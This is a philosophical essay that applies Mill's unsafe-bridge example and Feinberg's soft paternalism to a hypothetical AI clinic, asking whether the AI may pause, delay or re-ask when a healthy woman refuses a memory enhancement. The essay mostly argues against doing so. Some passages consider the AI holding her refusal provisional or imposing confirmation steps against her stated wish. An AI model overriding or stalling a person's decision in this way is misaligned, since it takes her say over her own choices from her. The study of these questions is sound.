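# Mill's Unsafe Bridge and the Refusal of Enhancement: Whether an AI May Delay, Ask Again or Pause

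## What Mill wrote about the unsafe bridge

Paternalism is interference with a person, against her will, on the ground that she will be better off for it. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a state that makes motorcyclists wear helmets and a husband who hides the sleeping pills from his depressed wife. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill opposed nearly all paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859), an essay on how much power society may hold over the individual. He held that force may be used against an adult only to prevent harm to other people, and that the adult's own good is not a sufficient reason. Yet late in the essay he described a man about to walk onto an unsafe bridge, and said that a passer-by may grab him. According to Jessica Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, this is the most famous case in which leaving an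 adult alone looks implausible.

Suppose an AI system runs a clinic and offers a healthy adult a procedure that would permanently improve her memory. She refuses. May the AI wait before treating her refusal as final, or ask her again next month? Mill never discussed an offer like this, so any answer drawn from him is an extrapolation and depends largely on exactly what he permitted at the bridge.

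### The passage in its setting

Mill discusses the bridge in the fifth chapter of *On Liberty*, "Applications", where he works through examples of two maxims. The first is that people are not accountable to society for conduct that concerns only themselves. If society dislikes such conduct, it may only advise, instruct or avoid the person, or try to persuade him. The second is that people are accountable for conduct that damages the interests of others.

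Mill introduces the bridge while discussing the sale of poisons. A buyer may want poison for murder, but he may also want it for innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would stop both kinds of buyer. This raises the question of how far a government may go to prevent crimes and accidents. Mill thinks governments abuse prevention more easily than punishment, because one can describe almost any freedom as making some offence easier to commit. He offers the bridge as a concession in the middle of that warning, which is a reason not to read it too broadly.

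Mill grants that guarding against accidents is a proper job for public authority. If an officer, or anyone else, sees a person starting across a bridge "which had been ascertained to be unsafe" and has no time to warn him, Mill says they "might seize him and turn him back, without any real infringement of his liberty". Mill's reason is that liberty "consists in doing what one desires", and this man "does not desire to fall into the river".

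However, Mill writes that when harm is not certain and there is "only a danger of mischief", only the person himself can judge whether his motive justifies the risk. He thinks others should warn the person but not stop him by force. He makes exceptions for children, the delirious, and people in "some state of excitement or absorption" that keeps them from fully using their judgment.

### What each condition does

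In Mill's example, somebody has already found the bridge to be unsafe. The officer acts on that established fact, and a hunch would not be enough.

The lack of time matters more. Mill prefers warning people to seizing them, so if the officer had another thirty seconds, he should use them to warn the man. The philosopher C. L. Ten reads the passage this way in The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, where he argues that the man's ignorance justifies a "temporary restriction of his freedom", and only if there is no time to warn him. "Temporary" is Ten's word. Mill writes that the officer may turn the man back, without saying that this holds only until the man has been warned. But that limit follows fairly easily, because once the man is on the bank there is time to tell him. Ten adds that if the man then condemns the interference, his objection makes any further seizure wrong, but not the first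 one.

The argument from desire is odd, because the man does want to cross the bridge and the officer stops him. Mill must be assuming that the man would no longer want to cross if he stopped believing the bridge would hold. That is a safe assumption here, since hardly anyone wants to fall into a river. It is less safe when people disagree about whether the thing to be avoided is bad at all.

Mill's example also raises a puzzle about certainty. Unsafe bridges do not always collapse, yet Mill treats the fall as certain and contrasts it with cases where there is only a danger of harm. Read strictly, he allows force only when the harm is certain and there is no time to give a warning. He does not discuss a man who unknowingly walks onto a bridge that will probably collapse and who cannot be warned in time. The strict reading would forbid stopping this man by force, even though a warning is impossible.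 Ten's account would let us grab him, because it rests on what the walker doesn't know. The strict reading is closer to Mill's wording, though most people would act on Ten's.

Mill turns next in *On Liberty* to drug labels, and this discussion helps show how much interference he will tolerate. He thinks the law may make sellers label a poison as dangerous, since "the buyer cannot wish not to know" that it is poisonous. But it may not require a doctor's certificate in every case, because that would make the drug always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. So Mill would force information on a buyer who never asked for it if receiving it burdens her very little, but he objects when a safeguard makes her purchase expensive or prevents it.

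Antal Szerletics, in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity*, finds in Mill's exception for "excitement or absorption" a rudimentary version of what lawyers now call mental capacity, the ability to make decisions about one's own life. He also shows that Mill did not want others to infer incapacity from a strange choice. Mill worried about people who were brought before a lunacy commission for doing "what nobody does", or for not doing "what everybody does". The second phrase would describe someone who turns down an enhancement that all her neighbours have taken. Her refusal may be unusual, even foolish, but on Mill's view that is not evidence that she is unfit to make it.

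Mill says that when a person is merely in danger, we should warn her and then let her go on, but people often summarize him as allowing us to stop anyone in danger. Scholars are more careful, but their summaries also leave out conditions. In *Between Autonomy and State Regulation* (2012), Raphael Cohen-Almagor writes that Mill allows us to stop a person when we "suspect" that she is oblivious to the risk, though he adds that we must respect her decision if she crosses after a warning. Begon describes an intervention to make sure that the walker knows the state of the bridge. Neither mentions Mill's condition that there is no time to warn her, and omitting it makes the permission much wider than the one Mill gave.

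### Soft and hard paternalism

Mill did not use the word "paternalism". The American philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished "soft" from "hard" paternalism in 1971, as Szerletics recounts, at first calling them "weak" and "strong". Dworkin illustrates the distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with a variant of the bridge example. The walker speaks only Japanese and we speak none, so we cannot tell him that the bridge is damaged. A soft paternalist would hold him back by force to find out whether he knows. If he does know and still wants to cross, for instance because he means to kill himself, the soft paternalist has to let him pass. A hard paternalist thinks that we may at least sometimes stop him anyway.

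Broadly, soft paternalism is the view that others may protect a person from a self-harming choice only when the choice is not voluntary enough, or briefly, while they find out whether it is. A choice is voluntary when a person makes it with adequate knowledge and without coercion, delirium or a similar impairment, and voluntariness comes in degrees. Hard paternalism is the view that others may sometimes protect a person even from a choice she makes knowingly and freely.

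Published definitions of soft paternalism differ slightly. Dworkin's covers only interference to find out whether a choice is voluntary, while the one in Richard Arneson's *Paternalism* (1998) covers only interference with choices that are not voluntary. Feinberg's own definition, quoted in Arneson's *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), covers both. As Begon points out, some writers also use "soft paternalism" in a different sense, for help towards goals that a person already has. Feinberg's sense is the one relevant to the bridge.

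Dworkin's version of the bridge example differs from Mill's in both the obstacle and the purpose. Mill's officer has no time to warn the man, whereas Dworkin's onlooker shares no language with the Japanese-speaking walker, a problem that lasts until an interpreter arrives and could take hours to resolve. Mill's officer grabs the man to keep him out of the river, while Dworkin's soft paternalist does so to learn what he knows. Dworkin's example therefore gives more support than anything Mill wrote for holding a person's decision open while checking it.

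The suicide is Dworkin's addition too. The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive's *John Stuart Mill* page calls it extraordinary that Mill did not address suicide directly in the essay. Still, the addition fits Mill's reasoning, because he defends seizing the man on the ground that the man does not want to fall, and this defence does not cover someone who does.

Scholars disagree about whether this makes Mill a soft paternalist. Ten, in The Victorian Web text, says that Mill accepts a degree of soft paternalism and rejects hard paternalism. Arneson held in 1980 that Mill meant an absolute ban on paternalism, which Feinberg's formula severely qualifies. Cohen-Almagor, by contrast, calls Mill's paternalism "elastic", because on marriage and divorce Mill was ready to overrule people who knew what they were doing. Ten's description seems to fit the bridge example best when that example is taken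 by itself.

### The woman at the clinic

In the clinic example, the AI explains the procedure, books it and keeps the records. A healthy woman hears that the procedure would give her a lasting improvement in memory, and declines. The offer has no deadline, so she could accept it next week or in ten years. The procedure is an enhancement, meaning an intervention intended to raise a healthy person's capacities or lifespan beyond what they would otherwise have. To honor her refusal, the AI would treat it as final, and act on it, until she herself changes her mind.

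When a woman refuses an enhancement, the AI might pause, delay or ask again. A pause lasts seconds or minutes, while the AI checks that it heard her correctly and that she understood what she was turning down. It could repeat her answer back to her, or ask whether she realised that the effect would be permanent. A delay is a set period, such as fourteen days, during which the AI treats her refusal as provisional. Re-asking means that the AI accepts the refusal, then makes her the same offer some months later.

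Delaying an operation postpones the surgery, but when the AI delays the woman's refusal, she goes home without the procedure either way. The delay only means that her answer does not yet count, so it is unclear whether it interferes with her at all. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin calls an act paternalistic only if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, she has not consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will do her good. He calls the interference requirement the trickiest, but he counts "imposing requirements or conditions" among the clear cases. A delay that obliges her to come back and confirm her refusal fits that description fairly well. It is harder to say whether a fortnight's delay that ends by itself is interference, and a ten-second pause hardly is.

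Asking again seems even milder, at least the first time. A page of excerpts at Pomona College puts the bridge example next to a sentence from Mill's first chapter. Mill says there that a person's own good is a sound reason for "remonstrating with him, or reasoning with him", and even for entreating him (he does not say how many times), but never for compelling him.

The woman's case meets almost none of the conditions in *On Liberty*. Nobody has ascertained that her present condition is unsafe. She is well, and she will be just as well tomorrow if the AI does nothing. There is time to tell her everything the AI knows, since the offer never expires. She is an adult in her right mind. It is also hard to say what turning her back would mean, since the officer returns the walker to the bank where he stood a moment ago, and she has not left it. If there is a bridge at the clinic, it is the procedure,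 and a person steps onto it by saying yes. Taken literally, Mill's example gives a better reason to check an acceptance than to check a refusal.

The walker and the woman may both be mistaken. He does not know that the bridge is unsafe, and she may not know what she is declining. She may wrongly think, for example, that the effect wears off within a year. Her refusal would then rest on a false belief, as his next step does, and anyone who cares what she wants would have a reason to correct her. When there is time, Mill's remedy for a false belief is to tell the person, which the AI can do in a pause. To justify a fortnight's delay, the AI would need a reason that the bridge example does not provide, such as the size of the benefit or a loss that builds up while she stays as she is. Cohen-Almagor notes that Mill distrusted people who decide "irrevocably now" what will be best for them at some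 distant time, but the woman's refusal is not irrevocable, because she can return to the clinic any day.

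## The view that a refusal need only be met with a warning

On a strict reading of Mill, the AI in the clinic example may tell the woman what she is turning down, but it must honor her refusal if she still declines. It may not wait two weeks before treating her answer as final or require a second visit to confirm it. Mill and his defenders developed this position for choices such as whether to drink alcohol or wear a seat belt, so applying it to enhancement is an extrapolation.

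At the clinic there is plenty of time for a warning and no certain harm, but the strict reader's best point is about desire. Mill's officer has to guess what the walker wants from what nearly everybody wants, whereas the woman has told the AI what she wants. To set her answer aside in the name of her own desires, the AI would have to claim that she wants something other than what she said. That is possible, but the AI has much weaker evidence for it than the officer had for his guess, since plenty of people would not want a clinic to alter a healthy brain.

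Suppose the clinic's records showed that seven in ten people who decline later wish they had accepted. The strict reader would still call this a mere danger, and Mill leaves dangers to the person's own judgment. In a passage Ten quotes in The Victorian Web text, Mill says that interference for someone's own good rests on "general presumptions", which may be wrong and which, even when right, others may easily misapply to a particular person. The woman may be one of the three in ten who would not regret declining. The AI should include the figure in its warning, but it may not use the figure to discount her answer.

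Ten also argues that we tend to assume people get little from activities we don't admire. People often say that a seat-belt law burdens drivers very little, whereas a ban on mountain climbing would take away something valuable. Ten replies that many drivers who leave the belt off would disagree. We can make the same mistake about someone who refuses an enhancement. A person who would love a better memory can easily see what the woman gives up by refusing one, but not what she keeps. She may be glad, for example, that old quarrels fade. An AI that counted only what she gives up would find almost every refusal unreasonable.

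Ten accepts that, under the strict view, people who are free to choose will sometimes choose badly and harm themselves. The view also depends heavily on the warning. The libertarian writer Bill Glod points out in *Soft Paternalism* that some information is so complicated it would fill pages of fine print that few people would finish. The information about a permanent change to memory may well be this complicated. The AI would have to pick out the few facts most likely to matter to her, such as the risks, the permanence of the effect and her option to accept later.

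### Arneson's defence of the ban

By 1980 many philosophers had abandoned or qualified Mill's ban on paternalism. In an article written before his encyclopedia entry, Dworkin argued that utilitarianism cannot support a ban as close to absolute as Mill's. If interfering sometimes does more good than harm, a utilitarian should sometimes interfere. Dworkin thought that even respect for free choice allows restricting some decisions, such as those that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible. In "Legal Paternalism", Feinberg defended soft paternalism in place of the ban.

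Arneson set out to show that the ban, on its best interpretation, survives both men's objections and is in any case more appealing than their alternatives.

As Arneson summarizes him, Dworkin would allow some restrictions in order to heighten a person's "ability to lead a rationally ordered life". A better memory plausibly improves that ability, so this reasoning could support pressing the procedure on the woman. Dworkin's concern about dangerous and irreversible decisions points the other way, since she could reverse a refusal but not an acceptance. Arneson answers by separating freedom from autonomy. He defines freedom as the opportunity to act on one's desires, and autonomy as making voluntary choices about one's own life and taking responsibility for how they turn out. Paternalism may give a person more freedom over the years, but it reduces her autonomy because somebody else has made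 the decision.

With a better memory, the woman might learn languages or qualify for work that she cannot do now. If the AI overrode her refusal, she would gain those options but lose her say over whether to have them. A two-week delay would take far less from her, but during that time the AI would still be deciding whether her refusal counts as an answer.

Arneson objects to Feinberg that a demanding standard of voluntariness turns into a standard of rationality. If only calm and well-reasoned choices count as voluntary, then any choice against a person's interests becomes a reason to doubt that it was voluntary, and a soft paternalist can interfere almost as often as a hard one. Arneson also holds that impulsive and irrational acts can express someone's settled character. If the woman says no before the AI has finished its second sentence, the AI might infer that she hasn't thought about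 it. But she may have made up her mind years ago, or she may simply dislike anyone tampering with her mind. In either case, her quick answer is as much her own as a slow one would be.

This is a good objection to a long inquiry into her reasons but a much weaker one to a pause, because an AI that asks only whether she heard the word "permanent" has not confused voluntary choices with rational ones.

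Arneson later changed his mind. Edmundson (2005) quotes him as concluding that "there is no successful case against hard paternalism to be made", and replies on Feinberg's behalf that Arneson underrates the drawbacks of hard paternalism. Arneson's change of mind doesn't refute his 1980 argument, but the strict reader can no longer cite him as a supporter.

Jonathan Riley kept to the strict reading, as the title of his handbook chapter *Mill's absolute ban on paternalism* (2018) indicates. One way to defend an absolute ban is to define harm as damage that a person suffers against her wishes. On that definition, the fall would harm the walker, but a woman who understands the offer and declines it suffers no harm, however much she gives up, so a paternalist would have nothing to prevent. A critic can fairly answer that this argument assumes its conclusion in the definition, since a choice may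 leave her much worse off whether or not she minds.

### Delay as a tax on refusing

In *On Liberty*, Mill objects to some measures that fall short of a ban, so defenders of a delay cannot assume that he would accept it just because it forbids nothing. He says that taxing alcoholic drinks solely to make them harder to get is "a measure differing only in degree from their entire prohibition", and that it could be justified only if prohibition could. The tax is a prohibition for people who cannot afford the higher price, he says, and a penalty on a particular taste for everyone else. He also rejects limiting the number of beer-houses to reduce temptation, because he thinks this treats working people as children.

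Suppose the AI keeps the woman's appointment booked for fourteen days and cancels it only if she confirms her refusal at the end, so that some people will give in. Most people who decline would confirm, and for them the extra step is a small penalty for saying no. Others would forget, fall ill or miss the message, and their refusals would not take effect. They are roughly like Mill's drinker who cannot afford the tax, although they could still refuse on the day of the appointment.

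The comparison with a tax fails for a delay that ends by itself. If the AI cancels the appointment at once and marks her refusal as provisional for two weeks, she already has what she asked for and bears no burden. She might still resent that her refusal is not yet treated as final, but that is not much like a tax.

Mill judges a burden by its purpose as well as its size. He approves of taxing alcohol to raise revenue, even at the rate that raises the most, because governments have to tax something and should choose what people can best spare. By the same reasoning, a clinic that processes all its cancellations every second Friday may make the woman wait two weeks without wronging her, because nobody is trying to change her mind. This makes the strict view hard to enforce, since a clinic can usually find an administrative reason for a delay. But Mill excuses the revenue tax because some taxation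 is unavoidable, which is not true of a two-week wait to record a refusal on a computer.

*John Stuart Mill, soft paternalist* quotes Cass Sunstein, who prefers to rank paternalistic measures on a continuum by how much they burden the person choosing. He sees a big difference between a severe criminal ban on smoking marijuana and a nominal fine. Mill could agree that the difference is big and still deny that a small fine needs only a small justification. On his view people's pleasures are their own concern, so a tax meant to discourage them is wrong because of its purpose, whatever the rate. The objection to the purpose is persuasive, but the claim about justification seems too strong, because it implies that a penny tax on a bottle of gin, meant to discourage drinking, needs as good a defence as a ban on gin. A strict reader can reasonably object to a delay that the AI imposes to wear down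 refusals without claiming that every small burden is as hard to justify as a ban.

### Labels, registers and certificates

Mill did accept some burdens on people who buy poison. He allowed a warning label and rejected a compulsory medical certificate. Between the two he placed what Jeremy Bentham had called "preappointed evidence", a record made at the time of a transaction in case of a later dispute. Contracts were the familiar example, because the law enforces them only if the parties have observed formalities such as signatures and witnesses. For poisons, Mill suggested that the seller might have to record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quality and quantity sold, and the buyer's stated purpose. If the buyer had no prescription, a third person might have to be present. Mill thought such rules would generally be "no material impediment" to getting the poison.

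A confirmation step at the clinic could resemble any of these measures. If the AI tells the woman that the effect is permanent, it is acting as a label. If it repeats her answer and logs the time, it is making an entry in a register, which protects her if the clinic later claims she agreed and protects the clinic if she complains that nobody made her the offer. If the AI will not accept her refusal until a psychologist certifies that she is competent, the step is like Mill's medical certificate, and his objection applies, because an appointment costs money and some people cannot get one. Having to come back after a fortnight and refuse again is less of a burden, but it is closer to the certificate than to the register, because her refusal has no effect until she makes the extra trip.

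However, Mill's reasons for the register don't carry over well to the clinic. He proposed it as a precaution against crime, and declining a memory procedure is not a means of committing one. A seller of poison may insist on knowing what it is for, but on the strict view the AI may only ask the woman for her reasons, and may not make accepting her refusal depend on her answer. The formalities for contracts also help to stop courts from holding people to agreements that they never validly made. At the clinic that danger arises when a patient consents, which is why patients sign a form before an operation. A refusal commits the woman to nothing, so she can change her mind without breaking a promise.

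Mill defended labelling poison on the assumption that a buyer cannot wish not to know that it is poisonous. But a woman who turns down an enhancement might well wish not to know more, for instance because she would find it unsettling to hear in detail how much she could have remembered. A buyer can also ignore a label, whereas an AI could keep talking until she has heard everything. Glod accepts warnings but says that coercively imposed ones "raise thornier issues". To be consistent, the strict reader should let her cut the warning short, even though she may then leave with a false belief that one more sentence would have corrected.

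### How paternalistic was Mill?

So far the strict reader has relied mostly on one book. Cohen-Almagor argues that Mill's general statements about liberty conflict with the specific measures he supported. Mill defended laws forbidding couples to marry unless they could show they had the means to support a family. He wanted to fine fathers whose children had not learned to read, and he opposed legal enforcement of slavery contracts. In a letter to Harriet Taylor, he approved of social pressure against divorce by mutual consent. The historian Gregory Claeys also thinks Mill was more interventionist across his work than his reputation suggests. *Against Paternalism* (1980), which starts from the idea that human life is developmental, argues that Mill's own views entail paternalism.

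The strict reader can explain most of these examples as something other than paternalism towards adults. The reading test protects children, whom Mill exempted from his principle. Cohen-Almagor reports that Mill justified the marriage laws by arguing that nobody has a right to bring children into the world for other people to support, which is an argument about harm to others. In *On Liberty* Mill finds "considerable force" in the case against public gambling-houses but declines to decide whether it justifies punishing their keepers, though Cohen-Almagor says that he advocated prohibiting the houses.

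Divorce is harder for the strict reader to explain away. Cohen-Almagor describes a case in which the couple agree and no third party is harmed, and Mill regarded social pressure, like the law, as a threat to liberty. The strict reader can fairly say that a private letter carries less weight than a book Mill chose to publish, but in doing so accepts that Mill did not always keep to the rule.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as paternalism. Arneson quotes Feinberg's formula for soft paternalism and treats it as a retreat from Mill. Cohen-Almagor ascribes the same formula, almost word for word, to Mill himself. If Cohen-Almagor is right, Mill would allow a short check on whether a choice is voluntary, which is more than the strict reader allows. But the bridge passage does not show this, because Mill's officer acts to prevent a fall.

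Some of Cohen-Almagor's evidence also supports the strict reader. In *Principles of Political Economy*, Mill distinguished interference by command from giving advice and publishing information, and he thought commands needed a much stronger justification. He put the burden of proof on whoever recommends interfering. An AI that tells the woman the facts is giving advice. If it also decides when her answer starts to count, it is using a little authority over her, and under Mill's rule it would have to justify doing so.

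Mill's remarks on education are the most awkward passage in his work for the strict reader. "The uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation", he wrote in the same book, adding that the people who most need to become wiser usually want it least. One could say the same of the woman, who has only ever had an ordinary memory and so may be unable to judge what a much better one would be worth to her. Ten replies that Mill concluded only that the government should provide services people could use if they chose, and did not want it to coerce normal adults. Mill also thought that stopping people from acting on their own judgment tends to stunt their faculties, so a concern for the woman's development gives the AI a reason to let her decide. Education is probably the closest thing in Mill's work to enhancement, because it too raises a person's capacities, and Cohen-Almagor acknowledges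 that Mill did not advocate making it compulsory for adults.

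## The view that a refusal may be held while its voluntariness is checked

On a strict reading of Mill, the AI may tell the woman what she is turning down, but must then accept her answer. Joel Feinberg's rule for soft paternalism would let it do slightly more. The rule, from *Legal Paternalism* (1971), allows interference with self-harming conduct that is "substantially nonvoluntary", or a temporary intervention to find out whether it is. Feinberg kept both parts in *Harm to Self* (1986). The second matters most at the clinic, because it allows someone to delay a person who may turn out to have known exactly what she was doing. Feinberg was writing about states and dangerous conduct, so applying his rule to an AI and a declined enhancement is an extrapolation.

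Suppose a normally calm man who has been experimenting with hard drugs flies into a frenzy and grabs a butcher knife to cut his own throat. Feinberg says we may stop him, because a wish that comes from the drug is as foreign to him as somebody else's wish. Stopping him protects his will, which is why Feinberg thought soft paternalism "is really no kind of paternalism at all". On Feinberg's view, we may check whether a choice is truly the person's own, but the person decides whether it is wise.

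### Ignorance and haste at the bridge

Mill let the officer seize the walker only where there was no time to warn him. Feinberg quotes the passage but bases his own argument on what is likely. The officer cannot know that this particular man does not want to fall, but people rarely cross unsafe bridges on purpose and more often do so by mistake, so the officer should presume a mistake until he learns otherwise. This argument does not depend on a shortage of time. Later writers on soft paternalism read the example the same way. Fateh-Moghadam and Gutmann (2013), in *Governing [through] Autonomy*, describe a walker whom someone holds back temporarily because he may not know that the bridge is rotten, and Szerletics treats the case as one of missing information.

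Changing the example tests this reading. Suppose the man knows that the planks are rotten, wants to cross anyway, and is two steps away from them. There is no time to argue, but Feinberg would still not let the officer grab him, so haste alone does not justify interfering. Now suppose the man does not know, and the officer cannot tell him for some reason other than haste, such as the lack of a common language in Dworkin's version. Most people would still hold him back. The man's ignorance makes the interference permissible, and the shortage of time only explains why Mill's officer has to seize him instead of warning him.

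The argument is persuasive, but it justifies less at the clinic than a soft paternalist might hope, because a pause there will deal with most kinds of ignorance. To hold the woman's refusal overnight, the AI would have to identify a problem that a question cannot settle today, such as her still being groggy from a sedative.

Some false beliefs make no difference to a refusal. Feinberg borrows from Aristotle the distinction between acting in ignorance and acting by reason of ignorance. The woman who thinks the effect wears off within a year could be doing either. If she is declining because a temporary effect isn't worth the trouble, her refusal depends on the mistake. But if she doesn't want anyone to touch her brain, she would refuse a permanent effect even more firmly. The AI can usually find out which by correcting her and asking whether her answer changes.

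### How voluntary a choice has to be

In 1971 Feinberg took his standard from Aristotle's idea of deliberate choice, which requires time, information and a clear head. By 1986 he thought this far too demanding, because so few acts would pass that a soft paternalist would interfere almost as often as a hard one. This change concedes a good deal to Arneson's complaint that voluntariness was turning into rationality. To show how demanding such a standard could be, Feinberg listed the conditions for a perfectly voluntary choice. The chooser must be competent, well informed and free from coercion and subtle manipulation. She must also not be tired, agitated, in a great hurry or suffering from a headache. Feinberg expected his readers to struggle to remember many choices of their own that met every condition.

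Feinberg replaced the fixed standard with one that varies with the harm. The more serious and likely the harm, the more voluntary a choice must be before others are obliged not to interfere, and the standard rises further if the harm is irrevocable. If a man is about to put cherry jam on his toast, thinking it is strawberry, a friend might mention it but may not stop him by force. If he is pouring arsenic on his eggs, the friend must step in and find out whether he knows. Feinberg would also require a choice to be more voluntary when the chance of serious injury is 50 percent than when it is 20 percent. He offers no formula, and he doubts that one can always say which of two acts is more voluntary.

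Feinberg denies that letting the amount of harm affect whether a choice counts is a concession to hard paternalism. The soft paternalist wants to prevent harms that people have not truly chosen, and it makes sense to check more carefully whether a person has chosen a harm when a mistake would harm them more. A bank similarly checks a large transfer more carefully than a small one without judging how its customers should spend their money.

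For Feinberg, a risk may be unreasonable because the person's goal isn't worth it, or because she could reach the same goal more safely. He refuses to raise the standard of voluntariness because others think little of her goal, as that would replace her values with theirs. But if she does not know about the safer route, he counts her choice as less voluntary until someone tells her. So if the woman declines because she dreads surgery, and the clinic offers the same effect as a course of tablets, the AI should mention the tablets. If she declines because she likes her memory as it is, the AI may think this a poor reason, but it cannot demand a clearer refusal on that account.

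### Refusing and accepting

Suppose the woman says yes. The effect is permanent, and suppose one patient in two hundred develops incurable chronic headaches. The harm is unlikely but serious and irreversible, so on Feinberg's rules her acceptance has to meet a fairly high standard of voluntariness. The AI should make sure she knows about the headaches and the permanence, that she is sober, and that her employer isn't pushing her into it. If she is very excited, it might book her for next week instead of this afternoon. It might even put her in touch with someone who regrets the procedure. Feinberg suggests something similar for a person about to start taking an addictive drug, who may understand the danger only in the abstract until he has talked to advanced addicts.

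If she instead says no, she keeps the memory she has and can come back. Feinberg distinguishes between protecting people from harm and making them better off against their will, which he says one might call "extreme paternalism". His soft paternalist rule covers only harmful conduct. On the most natural reading, declining an improvement is not harmful conduct, because it leaves her no worse off, so the rule gives the AI no ground for delaying her refusal. Feinberg says that, as far as the soft paternalist is concerned, people may act as nonvoluntarily as they like provided that no harm comes of it. A mistaken refusal, like the cherry jam, would then give the AI a reason only to speak up.

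A soft paternalist could answer that a lifetime with a worse memory than she might have had is a kind of harm. The standard of voluntariness for refusing would still be low, because she can return to the clinic if she changes her mind. A tired woman with a headache could refuse offhandedly and her refusal would be voluntary enough, though an equally offhand acceptance would not be.

This asymmetry does not hold for every medical decision. When a patient with appendicitis refuses an operation, refusal is the dangerous answer, so Feinberg's rules require his choice to be more voluntary than if he had agreed. With enhancement, consent is usually the more dangerous answer because the patient starts out healthy. Refusal could become the more dangerous answer if the procedure worked only before the age of forty and the woman was thirty-nine. Her refusal would soon become irrevocable, and a soft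 paternalist who counts losing the chance of enhancement as a harm would have a reason to check her refusal more carefully.

### Checks in medicine

Fateh-Moghadam and Gutmann call interference "procedural paternalism" when it lasts only until others know whether a person is acting autonomously. They give three medical examples. Doctors may interrupt a suicide attempt long enough to find out whether the person is mentally ill. They may provisionally resuscitate a patient when it is unclear what his advance directive (a record of the treatments he would refuse) requires. And in Germany a living person may donate an organ only after a commission has declared that it sees no evidence that the donation is involuntary.

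In the suicide and resuscitation cases, the person may die unless somebody acts at once, and his conduct or papers give the doctors a particular reason for doubt. The organ donor's check is routine. He may have shown no sign of confusion or pressure, but the law sends every donor to the commission, and he has to undergo a series of psychological or psychiatric tests and disclose very private motives. At the clinic, the AI would be responding to evidence if it stopped the woman because she had just said that the effect wears off, but it would be running a routine check if it questioned everyone who declined.

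Fateh-Moghadam and Gutmann object that procedural paternalism also restrains people who act with full autonomy. A donor who knows his own mind loses time and privacy to a procedure he never needed. For him, they argue, the difference between soft and hard paternalism is at best one of intensity. Feinberg's point about protecting people from choices that are not really theirs does not apply to this donor, because the choice was his own.

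The soft paternalist has to admit this. He can answer that nobody could have known it beforehand, and that letting someone give up a kidney under family pressure is much worse than making a willing donor wait. Fateh-Moghadam and Gutmann accept this sort of weighing. They compare the freedom that an intervention takes away with what the person would suffer if she went ahead and her decision proved defective, and they usually prefer a procedure to a ban. But this comparison counts against holding the woman's refusal, because she can make another appointment if it turns out to be a mistake. Where a mistake would do a person little harm, they think her freedom may prevail even if others have established that she is not fully autonomous.

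German courts give some weight to refusals from people who lack that autonomy. Fateh-Moghadam and Gutmann describe a man with a paranoid psychosis who had tried to kill his wife and daughter, and who resisted antipsychotic drugs in a psychiatric hospital. In 2011 the Federal Constitutional Court held that compulsory treatment interfered with his rights despite his illness. The court allowed such treatment as an exception, but said that officials may not override a patient's will merely because his preferences differ from the average. A healthy woman's muddled refusal surely deserves at least as much weight. If the AI finds that she misunderstood the offer, it still does not have her consent and can only explain the offer again.

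A check can also distort the decision it is meant to test. According to Fateh-Moghadam and Gutmann, the German commissions confront donors with risks and worst cases in a setting like an examination, which can exaggerate small dangers and frighten people. An AI checking a refusal would be more likely to err in the other direction, by listing everything the woman stands to lose. If she then changed her answer, it would be hard to tell whether she had corrected a mistake or given in to pressure.

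### Where to put the threshold

Szerletics objects that nobody can objectively decide how voluntary a choice must be before others stop interfering. Feinberg's variable standard makes this harder, because the threshold then also depends on a judgment about harm. Fateh-Moghadam and Gutmann share this concern, and warn that people can pass off hard paternalism as soft by moving the threshold.

Trout, in *A Restriction Maybe, But Is It Paternalism?*, thinks that many decisions may be less than voluntary because of cognitive biases, the systematic errors that ordinary competent adults make. He would allow an intervention if the person would have decided differently with full information and without bias. Since people often prefer to keep what they already have, an AI that used this test could question almost every refusal of an enhancement. Fateh-Moghadam and Gutmann reply to proposals of this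 type that legal autonomy is a low threshold, which a person either reaches or does not. Any decision could be more rational, but a person who has reached the threshold is free to be unreasonable.

Soft paternalists can accept some arbitrariness. A minimum voting age is unfair to a well-informed sixteen-year-old, but everyone knows it in advance, and officials cannot adjust it for voters they dislike. The more serious worry is who controls the threshold. A clinic that earns money from acceptances has an incentive to insist on very clear refusals and settle for vague consent, which is the reverse of what Feinberg's rules recommend, so it should not be free to set the standard case by case.

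Szerletics also points out that a voluntary choice may not be autonomous if the person's preferences come from indoctrination. Suppose the woman grew up among people who thought it shameful to alter the mind. She is informed, sober and under no threat, so she passes Feinberg's test, but on some theories of autonomy her upbringing would count against her refusal. It would be unwise to make upbringing part of a check. The same doubt would apply to a woman who accepts enhancement because everyone around her admires a good memory, and few people's values would pass an inquiry into their origins.

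Another objection is that the soft view protects too little, because it protects only voluntary choices. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, calls this "personal sovereignty lite". Feinberg compares a person's authority over her life to a nation's authority over its territory. But a nation may base its policies on dreams and delusions, and nobody thinks the United States could send troops into Mexico because the Mexican government believed a false theory. It is not obvious why a person should lose her protection when she is badly informed, or when she is impulsive, since impulsive acts can be in character.

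Feinberg had answered an earlier version of this complaint with the example of a salt shaker. If someone switches the labels on the salt and the arsenic, the diner who seasons his food has not chosen to poison himself, and Feinberg asks why he should want a right to make that mistake. This is a good answer about ignorance, but it doesn't show that impulsiveness should count in the same way. The dispute matters little for refusals of an enhancement, since the variable standard already lets an impulsive refusal stand. It matters more when the woman impulsively accepts, because Feinberg might make her wait and a firm believer in her sovereignty would not. Arneson raises the comparison with nations without endorsing its conclusion. He thinks the voluntariness of a choice should not count for so much, either for or against interfering, since people can choose quite voluntarily and still ruin their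 lives.

### What may start a check, what it may ask and when it must stop

The AI needs a reason to doubt that a refusal is voluntary before it starts a check, and thinking the refusal foolish is not such a reason. In a note to the 1971 essay, Feinberg observes that perfectly rational people can have desires that other rational people find unreasonable, so one unreasonable desire is weak evidence of general irrationality. He allows that an extremely strange choice may justify a closer look, but he then wants independent evidence of illness, because otherwise the choice itself would be used to prove the illness that discredits it. At the clinic, the AI could reasonably start a check if the woman makes a factual error, slurs her speech, or has a companion who keeps answering for her.

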